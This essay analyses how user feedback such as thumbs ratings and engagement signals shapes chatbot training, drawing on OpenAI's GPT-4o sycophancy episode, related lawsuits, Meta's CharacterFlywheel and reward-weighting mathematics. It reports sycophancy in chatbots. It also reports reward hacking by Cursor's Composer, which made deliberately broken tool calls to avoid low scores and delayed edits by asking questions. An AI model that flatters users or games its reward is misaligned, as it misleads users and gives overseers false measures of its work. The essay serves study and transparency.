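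- OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August. Its table of contents has no entry for sycophancy. The nearest measure is emotional reliance, tested in deliberately difficult simulated conversations, where 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers complied with policy, compared with 98.9% for the previous default. OpenAI regarded the two as largely comparable.
- In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, the company credits better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning". The card's section on training does not describe the grading.

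OpenAI lists "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among its data in the training sections of the April and August cards. That phrase could cover a thumbs-up or any ordinary message. The wording leaves open whether ratings are used as a reward, as do OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages.

OpenAI publishes exact coefficients for some of its tests, but the documents below give no such number for any reward signal. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers that can favour long responses, OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. A reader can recalculate the score with a different deduction and see whether the ranking of models changes.

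| Date | Record | Use of user feedback | Used as a reward for the chatbot? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 29, 2025 | OpenAI, first post | Thumbs help teach models to apply the Model Spec | Not specified | No number; plan to "heavily weight" long-term satisfaction |
| May 2, 2025 | OpenAI, second post | Thumbs in training and in A/B tests | Yes, as an additional signal | None given |
| August 4, 2025 | OpenAI, post on what it optimizes for | "Changed how we use feedback"; watches return visits | Not specified | None given |
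| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 card, passages on the router and sycophancy | Model switches and preference rates train the router | A sycophancy score is; no mention of thumbs | None given |
| November 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Liked exchanges in training HH; return visits in choosing it | Liked exchanges possibly; return visits not reported as one | "Too heavily", without a number |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 card, training section and test of flagged errors | Conversations flagged for errors serve as a test | No reward signal named | None given |
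| August 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 card, training section and test of flagged errors | Conversations flagged for errors serve as a test | No reward signal named | None given |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card, training section | Not mentioned | No reward signal named | None given |

### The promise of long-term satisfaction

In April 2025, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would be a substantial change if the company carried it out, so it matters whether anyone could check it. By August, OpenAI said it was "improving how we measure real-world usefulness over the long term". This wording replaced satisfaction with usefulness and didn't mention heavy weighting, and the measure was apparently still being developed.

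The only concrete measure in the August post is whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which OpenAI takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, gave the Times the same explanation in November. Yet HH, the version OpenAI withdrew, had done well on daily return. People can make short visits every day out of habit or dependence, so frequent returns may not indicate usefulness even if, as OpenAI says, less time in the product is often a good sign.

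The company also had evidence that heavy use can go along with poor wellbeing. With researchers at MIT, its safety team surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused those outcomes, because lonely people may use it more, but it does mean that a developer cannot assume its chatbot has helped the users who return to it. The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues considered the study too small and that the idea lapsed for months. The company introduced the prompts with the August post.

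In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, according to four employees, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This was a measurable business target for engagement, but the article contains no evidence that OpenAI turned it into a training reward.

A checkable definition of long-term satisfaction would need the same precision. It would have to specify a question to ask users or a behaviour to count, a measurement period, and a rule for crediting earlier answers. The rule is difficult to write because someone who reports in June that ChatGPT has helped them may have read hundreds of its answers since April, and the rule has to determine which of them to reward. OpenAI specified none of these in the August post or in the training sections of the 2026 cards.

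OpenAI has since measured something narrower and easier to define. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update released on October 3, and that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. An outsider with access to both versions could attempt a similar test. But the result measures how answers compare with the standard OpenAI wanted, not how satisfied a user is months later.

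### What the lawsuits add

Lawsuits can force a company to produce records that no journalist could obtain. But a lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what they intend to prove. The claims in it are allegations, even though the complaint is a court record.

Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they claim, among other things, that ChatGPT was defectively designed, which could make OpenAI's training choices relevant. TIME (2025) reported that the October amendment changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. Jay Edelson, one of their lawyers, told the magazine that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". Edelson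 was talking about safeguards on conversations about self-harm, which a developer can loosen without changing any user-feedback signal. OpenAI has acknowledged that, as a defendant, it must respond to the "specific and serious allegations" in the case.

Later complaints deal with sycophancy more directly. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "specifically to encourage user engagement" and to hold sycophantic conversations that kept the user hooked. The complaint therefore alleges a purpose, while OpenAI's own account describes a side effect that its tests missed. An outsider would need planning documents or testimony to decide between the two.

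Some of the apparent support for these claims comes from OpenAI's posts. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) presents as an admission the company's statement that GPT-4o had skewed towards "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses. The Florida Attorney General, who sued in June 2026, relied on the same statement. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the state's complaint treats sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o. In that post, OpenAI admitted the behaviour but called it a mistake and did not concede that it was intentional. Because both complaints rely on OpenAI's statement, they are not independent evidence of the skew.

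The number of lawsuits can mislead in the same way. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states share the same counsel and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The states cite sycophancy and the models' imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency, but their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported in November that California's attorney general had also accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. A court could rule on whether OpenAI's safety claims were deceptive without establishing how much a thumbs-up counted in training.

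The valuable material for that question is whatever OpenAI has to hand over. New York's attorney general has demanded documents on user engagement and model sycophancy, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. Private plaintiffs can seek records through discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Many of the private cases in California are now in one coordinated proceeding, No. 5431, so a single set of requests might serve several families. The most useful requests would ask for the reward settings of HH and GG, any retraining experiments OpenAI ran after the rollback, and the messages in Model Behavior's Slack channel.

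## Listing every place where user feedback enters training

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback, but it did not explain the change. Even a more specific statement, such as "We do not use thumbs data as a reward," could be true of a model that users' reactions had shaped in other ways, for example through the choice of fine-tuning examples. To learn whether user feedback shaped a model, an outsider has to ask about every point where feedback can enter training.

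The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to summarise their training content on a fixed template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers use it to state whether they trained on user interactions, with which services, and in what form, such as text or images. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticked "No" for interactions with the model itself and "Yes" for interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. This is probably because the public had not yet used GPT-6 Astra, while conversations with earlier models in ChatGPT fall under the "Yes". Neither answer shows what the conversations were used for, because the template has no questions about training stages or rewards. GPT-4o came out before the rule took effect, so OpenAI has until August 2, 2027 to publish a summary for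 it, and that summary need not mention thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

### The entry points

User feedback enters training most visibly as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, which OpenAI described in May 2025 and Meta tried with heart reactions. The reward can come from the reaction an answer received or from a reward model's prediction of that reaction. Developers could also use other signals, such as a return visit the next day, which Han and colleagues list. A developer's denial that it trains on thumbs ratings would not cover these.

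User feedback other than thumbs ratings can also supply data for a reward model. *WildReward* (2026) derives its labels from users' follow-up messages. Under its grading instructions, a reply such as "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" earns the preceding answer a 4, and a 5 requires explicit satisfaction. If the user's attitude is unclear, the grader may judge the answer directly and change a neutral 3 to a 4 for a good answer or a 1 for a misleading one. The labels therefore mix users' reactions with the grader's opinion, and a developer could describe the resulting model as a measure of answer quality without mentioning users.

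Rejection sampling is easy to leave out of a list of rewards, because its last step is ordinary fine-tuning. But it can have the same effect as reinforcement learning. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), a paper on a type of model best known for generating images, restates a known result about a version that keeps each answer $y$ with probability

$$P(\text{keep } y) = \exp\left(\frac{r(y) - r_{\max}}{\alpha}\right)$$

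Here $r(y)$ is the answer's score, $r_{\max}$ is an upper limit on scores, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the KL penalty. The kept answers exactly follow the target distribution of reinforcement learning with that penalty. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the upper limit is 2, the program keeps every answer that scores 2 and 37% of those that score 1. If the model writes equal numbers of both, 73% of the answers it then learns from will have scored 2.

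Developers usually keep the best of a fixed number of answers instead, because the exact method discards too many. The same paper shows that such methods still maximise a reward under a KL penalty, although they change the shape of the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adds that choosing from more answers raises both the reward-model score and the risk of reward hacking. A developer that uses thumbs ratings "only" for rejection sampling, but picks from many answers per prompt, could change its model more than one that gives those ratings a small weight in reinforcement learning.

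Users can influence training even when their feedback isn't used to score responses. A developer may choose training prompts from conversations that users complained about. It may also notice that users respond well to warmth and tell its annotators to prefer warm answers. A reward model trained on the annotators' choices then learns the same preference, even though users' clicks never enter the training data.

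The last place user feedback enters training is the choice between candidate models. This works like rejection sampling, except that the developer selects a whole model instead of an answer. OpenAI's choice of the candidate model HH is an example.

User feedback can change which answers people see without changing the model that writes them. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. At each turn the chatbot wrote four answers, and a reward model trained on user behaviour chose which one to display. This is called best-of-N sampling, and Lambert points out that it does not modify the underlying model. The method raised the share of new users still active after 30 days by up to 30%, yet Chai could truthfully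 have said that it had not trained its chatbot on user feedback.

Chai also published how it defined its labels and released a dataset of 50 million partial conversations. A list has to identify each signal precisely, because a developer could describe two signals as "user engagement" even when training on them has different effects. In Chai's results, a reward model that predicted whether the user would continue made conversations 23.6% longer and raised 30-day retention by 12.1%. One that predicted whether the user would accept the answer without asking for another made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%.

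### How Meta built CharacterFlywheel

The most detailed public example is a system for AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions that Meta built from Llama 3.1, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. The paper states the goal as "improving user engagement breadth and depth", so outsiders do not have to infer from lawsuits or leaked conversations whether Meta was training for engagement. Breadth is the average share of days in a test week on which a user engaged, and depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged. The paper does not define "engaged", although its appendix gives a user's "total sends" as an example of depth.

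User reactions cannot directly guide each update to the chatbot's parameters, so Meta built reward models as proxies for engagement. The main one learned from trained annotators, who saw a character's description, the conversation so far and alternative responses, and ranked the responses by how engaging they were. Nie and colleagues call these preferences their "primary reward signal", the phrase OpenAI used for whatever had restrained GPT-4o's sycophancy. Meta's primary signal rewarded engaging responses, so learning that OpenAI's also comes from annotators would explain little unless OpenAI published what it had asked them to prefer.

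Meta also experimented with models that predict five user signals:

- continuing the conversation within ten minutes of a response
- a "love" emoji reaction
- a thumbs-up
- a thumbs-down
- written feedback on a response

In the end, Meta used only the continuation and thumbs-up signals, and only for rejection sampling. For each recent user conversation, one of several chatbots wrote candidate replies, and Meta kept the best one only if its score passed a threshold. The two user-signal models provided additional scores for ranking the replies. These models had tended to agree with the annotators' reward model about which chatbot versions were better. That agreement supports their reliability but also suggests that they may have added little new information.

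Although Meta used clicks this narrowly, users also influenced training outside rejection sampling. Reinforcement learning used real conversations as prompts, and Meta compared prompts from the latest version's traffic with prompts from older versions. When it trained the same starting model on each set, the recent prompts produced 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. Meta also used reward scores to select prompts for training. Choosing those with the lowest average scores over-represented role-play and romantic conversations fourfold, because long conversations scored lower regardless of quality. Meta switched to prompts whose responses varied most in score.

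A chatbot can pick up a style from its training prompts even when that style has no effect on the reward, and a complete list of rewards would not show this. In one experiment, researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the chatbot was copying the earlier turns of the conversations it trained on.

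User behaviour also shaped the annotators' work. Meta used feedback from the live product to revise the questions it asked annotators, and changed their guidelines after judging that V12, the twelfth version, used too many emojis. It also ran A/B tests for every update and for promising changes to the training recipe. Meta adopted one reinforcement-learning method when it produced 1.52% more engagement breadth than another, so users' behaviour influenced even the choice of training algorithm.

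### What the A/B tests showed

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The table gives the changes from week-long A/B tests and two win rates. A win rate is the percentage of prompts on which a reward model scores the new version's answer higher than the previous version's, so 50% means no difference. User traffic is prompts from the public product, and internal traffic comes from people testing the chatbot for Meta.

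| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.38% | +3.52% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.73% | +1.38% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

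According to the paper's introduction, seven versions improved on both measures, but the table shows only six, since V8 lost a little breadth and V12 lost depth. For four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14), both gains were larger than chance would easily explain. Even these gains don't show what user signals contributed, because each test compared whole versions that differed in many ways. For example, Meta attributes a 1.7% gain in breadth in V9 to on-request image generation. The paper includes no test of the same version with and without the continuation and thumbs-up scores.

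V12 is the clearest failure. The reward model preferred its answers on 70.7% of user prompts, the highest rate of any version, but on only 43.7% of internal prompts, and engagement depth dropped by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They think training had pushed the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scored highly but unreliably.

Meta concluded that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%, but gives the ceiling as 70% elsewhere in the paper. It also reports that V13 to V15 stayed below 65%, although V14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. V11 exceeded 65% too and did very well. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But V12 was Meta's only clear failure, and almost any rule can be made to fit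 a single case.

The paper leaves open whether user signals caused the failure. Nie and colleagues describe the reward in one passage as a composite of the annotators' model and the user-signal models, but in another they write that the annotators' model guided reinforcement learning. Later they cite "failure of the V12 experiment" as a reason to keep user-signal models out of reinforcement learning. This implies that V12 had used them there, though they never confirm it.

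### Four biases in models trained on clicks

Nie and colleagues concluded that four biases made user-signal models unsuitable as direct rewards. They reported no measurements of these biases, but the mechanisms are plausible.

Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and give the thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows, even if the question made that answer possible. Because the feedback comes after the later turn, a reward model trained on it learns to score a long, immediate answer higher than a useful question.

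The team also found that thumbs-up clicks were biased toward the ends of conversations, like the heart reactions that had led Meta's earlier chatbot to say goodbye too often. Nie and colleagues describe this as a reproduction of ChatGPT's sycophancy, but the comparison is loose. OpenAI never attributed its problem to the end of conversations, and a chatbot that endorses a user's delusions is more worrying than one that says good night too often.

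The other biases come from the answer's context. Some activities attract a higher ratio of positive to negative reactions than others, so the reward model can predict clicks by recognising an activity, such as romantic role-play or a request for an image, without assessing the answer. It can also rely too heavily on the user's mood in earlier turns, because a user who has been delighted so far will probably click thumbs-up even on a mediocre reply.

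Using clicks in rejection sampling instead of reinforcement learning does not remove these biases. Several replies to the same prompt will differ in length and in how warmly they say goodbye, so the delay and ending biases can still change which one is selected. A bonus for romantic role-play or for a happy user cannot affect that choice if it is the same for every reply to the prompt. But it could help the selected reply pass Meta's score threshold, and more of the fine-tuning data would then come from such conversations. This could only have happened if the user-signal scores counted towards the threshold, which the paper does not specify.

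### What Meta left out

Nie and colleagues name the parts of the composite reward in the CharacterFlywheel paper and call the annotators' model the primary one, but they do not give the weights, which is the paper's most important gap. They also omit the number of replies per prompt in rejection sampling, the score threshold, the proportions of the fine-tuning data and the full guidelines for annotators. An outsider can therefore trace where users' reactions entered training but cannot calculate how much they affected it.

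Some of the published figures are also hard to interpret. The main text treats the two win rates as results on different sets of prompts, but a caption says they come from reward models trained on different traffic. The main text also reports a spike in emojis in V11 and V12, but in the appendix 16.7% of V12's responses contain an emoji, compared with 20.2% of V10's. The emoji figures in the main text and the appendix may come from different prompts. These inconsistencies don't suggest that Meta was hiding anything, and they are visible only because it published so much. OpenAI's two posts contain too few numbers to contradict each other in this way.

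### A coding assistant that learns from users directly

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses the method that Meta rejected. It turns users' responses to its Composer model into rewards for reinforcement learning, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company can release a new version of the model as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

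Flattery probably has less effect on whether an edit stays in someone's code than on whether a user gives a thumbs-up, which may be one reason the direct approach is more workable here. The approach still led to reward hacking. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor's reward thus encouraged too many clarifying questions, whereas Meta's thumbs-up models undervalued them. An outsider who knew only that both companies learned from user feedback could not have predicted either result.

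Jackson and colleagues argue that users who need to get work done are hard to fool, and that a reward that truly captures what these users want must lead to a better model. The second claim is true by definition, but the dispute is over whether their reward does this. The researchers explain the two failures and how they fixed them, which OpenAI did not do for its thumbs signal. They do not publish the full reward function or its weights.

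### An inventory form

Existing disclosure standards cover some of the necessary information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. The indicators cover the five largest sources of usage data by volume, the instructions given to people who create training data, and the learning objective at each stage, but none specifically covers where users' reactions enter training. Volume is also a poor guide to influence, because a small number of clicks can train a reward model that then scores millions of answers. Among the six companies assessed in all three editions of the index, Meta came last and OpenAI second to last. Meta researchers published the CharacterFlywheel paper a few months later.

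The form below has a separate row for each entry point. It should cover one named version of a model, since Meta changed its recipe repeatedly across 15 versions. Each answer is "yes", "no" or "not disclosed", with details where available, and silence counts as "not disclosed". To deny using thumbs data, a developer would have to write "no" in several rows, and an auditor could check each one separately. The GPT-4o column draws on OpenAI's two posts, except for the detail about daily return, which comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries's reporting.

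| Field | CharacterFlywheel, final recipe | GPT-4o, April 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated goal | More engagement breadth and depth | Better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others"; no measurable target |
| 2. User signals tried, and how they become labels | Five; for most, 1 if the reaction occurs and 0 if not | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down; labels not disclosed |
| 3. Direct reward in reinforcement learning | No; unclear for V12 and earlier versions | Yes, as an additional signal |
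| 4. Data for another reward model | Yes; annotators rank responses in users' conversations | Not disclosed |
| 5. Rejection sampling or other selection of fine-tuning examples | Yes; continuation and thumbs-up | Not disclosed |
| 6. Choice of training prompts | Yes; recent user conversations, favouring those where reward scores vary most | Not disclosed |
| 7. Annotators' instructions | Yes; rank by how engaging, with questions revised after user feedback; full guidelines not disclosed | Not disclosed |
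| 8. Choice between candidate models | Yes; week-long A/B tests of breadth and depth | Yes; A/B tests of thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, reportedly including daily return |
| 9. Selection of answers after training | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| 10. Weights and other settings that control strength | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| 11. Signals dropped, and why | Love, thumbs-down and written feedback; continuation and thumbs-up performed more reliably | Not disclosed |

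## Stating the weights so that they can be interpreted

The form's row on weights is marked "not disclosed" for both CharacterFlywheel and GPT-4o. If OpenAI reported that the thumbs signal had a weight of 0.1 in the April 2025 update, the signal could still have outweighed the primary one despite its seemingly small weight. Its effect would also depend on how widely its scores varied, how OpenAI combined it with the other signals, and how far training let the model move.

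### How a combined reward changes the odds

The simplest way to combine reward signals is to multiply each one by its weight and add up the results:

$$R(x, y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, $r_i(x, y)$ is the score that signal $i$ gives the answer, and $w_i$ is the signal's weight. The KL penalty determines how strongly the model responds to this total. If $\beta$ is the size of the penalty (the $\alpha$ of the rejection-sampling formula) and training continues until nothing more can be gained, the model writes each answer with probability

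$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(R(x, y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the frozen copy and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)} \exp\left(\frac{R(x, a) - R(x, b)}{\beta}\right)$$

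*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), a Meta paper on training with many rewards, uses the same relation. Under this relation, only differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so a signal that gives every answer the same score has no effect, whatever its weight. Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Readers given the weights without $\beta$ can therefore tell how the signals compare with each other, but not how strongly they affect the model.

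Real training stops short of this optimum. DeepSeek trained *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) with a KL coefficient of 0.001. At that value, the formula would turn a reward gap of 1 into odds of $e^{1000}$ to 1, and the model would never write the worse answer. The number and size of the training steps also limit how much the model changes, so a reader needs to know those too.

### Weight and effective influence

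A signal's spread is the standard deviation of its scores across answers to the same prompt, or roughly how far a typical answer's score is from the average. Multiplying the signal's weight by its spread gives a simple measure of its effective influence.

Suppose a developer's primary reward signal has a weight of 0.9 and a spread of 0.2, so a typical difference in its scores changes the combined reward by 0.18. The thumbs signal has a weight of 0.1 but a spread of 2.0, so a typical difference changes the combined reward by 0.20. If one answer is better by a typical amount on the primary signal and another is better by a typical amount on thumbs, the second gets the higher combined reward. The developer could still truthfully say that its primary signal had nine times the weight. Engineers could also multiply every thumbs score by ten and divide the weight by ten, which would leave training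 unchanged but reduce the published weight to 0.01.

A signal's spread can change even if its weight stays the same, which is one way that fresher data could have weakened OpenAI's primary signal. If new fine-tuning examples made the model's answers more similar in whatever that signal measures, the signal's spread might fall from 0.2 to 0.1 and its contribution from 0.18 to 0.09.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how spread affects a widely used training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one prompt. The training program adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's spread. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. For a large group, the correlation between signal $i$ and the advantage $A$ is

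$$\text{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\, \sigma_i}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the spread of signal $i$ after weighting, $\sigma$ is the spread of the combined reward, and $X_i$ is the sum of the signal's covariances with the other signals, which is positive when they tend to rise and fall together. In the invented example, if the two signals are unrelated, the primary signal has a correlation of 0.67 with the combined reward and thumbs has 0.74. If the two signals tend to disagree, with a correlation of −0.5 between them, these figures fall to 0.42 and 0.58, and the gap widens. Candour and user approval may well conflict in this way, so a developer that publishes spreads should also publish the correlations between signals.

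Two rewards with equal weights can have very unequal influence on training if one varies more than the other. Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. In the training run they charted, readability scores varied more. With a Llama model, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model replied in simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. An AI judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time. When the researchers divided each score by its spread before adding them, the judge preferred the trained model 69% of the time, and both scores improved slightly.

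This rescaling, called normalisation, makes weights easier to interpret. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a paper on image generators, reports that without it the most variable reward dominates and the weights are extremely hard to tune. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) normalises two bonus rewards and gives each a weight of 0.1, so an answer one standard deviation above average on a bonus gains 0.1. But it adds the main reward without normalising it, so a reader who doesn't know that reward's spread can't tell whether 0.1 is a lot.

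Normalisation can also exaggerate trivial differences. Rescaling scores within the answers to each prompt leaves four answers with predicted chances of a thumbs-up between 2.10% and 2.12% about as far apart as four with chances between 1% and 10%. A developer should therefore say whether it normalised over the answers to one prompt or over a whole batch of prompts.

Even normalised weights can mislead when one objective is much easier than another. In the NVIDIA paper *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematical reasoning model with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, or pieces of words. With the correctness weight held at 1, cutting the length weight from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to a set of competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always upwards. The share clearly increased only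 when the weight was cut to 0.25. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which training on a weighted sum keeps improving the easy objectives while others get worse. Flattery may be easy in this sense, because a chatbot can add praise to any answer but can't make every answer correct. If so, halving the weight of a thumbs signal might leave a model almost as flattering as before.

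Twitter's ranking formula is a precedent for publishing such numbers. In March 2023 the company released the weights by which it multiplied the predicted probability of each kind of engagement with a tweet. In a worked example on the website *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply that the tweet's author engages with has a weight of 75. The reply's weight is 150 times the like's, but such replies are much rarer. A 20% chance of a like adds 0.10 to the tweet's score, while a 1% chance of such a reply adds 0.75, which is 7.5 times as much. According to Twitter's documentation, the company originally chose the weights so that each kind of engagement contributed about equally to the score on average.

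Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called the release "a big deal" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* but warned against assuming that a change in a tweet's score produces an equal change in its reach. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, though their reach could have grown by more or less than that. Only Twitter could measure the actual effect, by running an A/B test. The company had already updated its file of weights once by the time he wrote.

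### How three harmless changes can tip a model

The odds formula shows how changes that look beneficial one at a time can together make a model sycophantic, even if they don't interact. OpenAI suspected that such a combination had made its model sycophantic. In an example with invented numbers, the candid answer to a prompt starts with a combined reward 1.0 higher than the flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. The penalty $\beta$ is 0.2, and the frozen copy is equally likely to write either answer.

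| Changes made | Candid answer's lead | Odds, candid to flattering | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.0 | 148 : 1 | 0.7% |
| One | +0.6 | 20 : 1 | 4.7% |
| Two | +0.2 | 2.7 : 1 | 27% |
| All three | −0.2 | 0.37 : 1 | 73% |

Each change divides the odds against flattery by about 7.4. When the odds start at 148 to 1, a team testing any one change alone would find flattery in fewer than 5% of answers, and might miss it or accept it in exchange for other improvements. After all three changes, most answers contain flattery.

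The changes need not all be to the reward. Fresher fine-tuning data could alter $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which sets the odds from which reinforcement learning starts. Data that multiplied the odds of the flattering answer over the candid one by 7.4 would have the same effect as lowering the candid answer's reward by 0.4. That would explain how OpenAI could list new data and a new reward signal as parts of one cause.

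The tipping depends on $\beta$, however. If $\beta$ were 1 instead of 0.2, the odds would be 2.7 to 1 with no changes, 1.8 to 1 with one and 0.82 to 1 with all three. Flattery would already have been common before the update, and the model would have shifted toward it gradually. OpenAI's explanation is therefore mathematically possible, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it fits the settings OpenAI used.

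### Meta's published weights

Han and colleagues published the reward weights from their experiment with heart reactions, which is rare for a signal taken from real users. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot identically except for the weight on the "Love" reward model, which predicts hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The Love weight was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" one and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one.

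Meta applied these weights to whole streams of training, unlike the $w_i$ in the combined reward, so no single answer needs both a helpfulness score and a Love score. Each objective had its own reward model and its own prompts. Helpfulness used instructions and reasoning questions, safety used prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and Love used conversations from the live product. Meta adapted a method by Xu and colleagues in which the training program separately calculates how each objective would change the chatbot's parameters, multiplies each change by the objective's weight and adds the results.

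The program chose the best of four answers by rank, which ignores the scale of the scores, so reading the weights as multipliers in a sum would be badly misleading. Between the baseline and aggressive versions, the average helpfulness score changed by 0.25 and the average Love score by 0.007. Multiplying these changes by their weights, 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for Love, gives 0.175 and 0.002, which would suggest that Love hardly mattered when it actually mattered a good deal.

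The weights also add up to more than 1. Han and colleagues describe the two trained versions as having 10% and 30% Love weight, but Love's share of the total is 9.1% (0.1 out of 1.1) in the moderate version and 23.1% (0.3 out of 1.3) in the aggressive one. Helpfulness kept its weight of 0.7, yet its share fell from 70% to 64% in the moderate version and 54% in the aggressive one. OpenAI's primary reward signal could have lost influence in the same way.

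An objective's share of the total weight can differ from its share of the training. In GRPO, for example, a prompt contributes nothing to training if all the answers to it score the same, so an objective with many such prompts gets less training than its weight implies. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) adds a step to batch assembly so that the intended proportions between tasks hold in practice.

The table combines results from Meta's A/B test, which covered at least a million prompts per version, and from tests on fixed sets of prompts.

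| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love's share of total weight | 0% | 9.1% | 23.1% |
| Hearts from users, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
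| Follow-up questions, compared with baseline | – | About half | About half |

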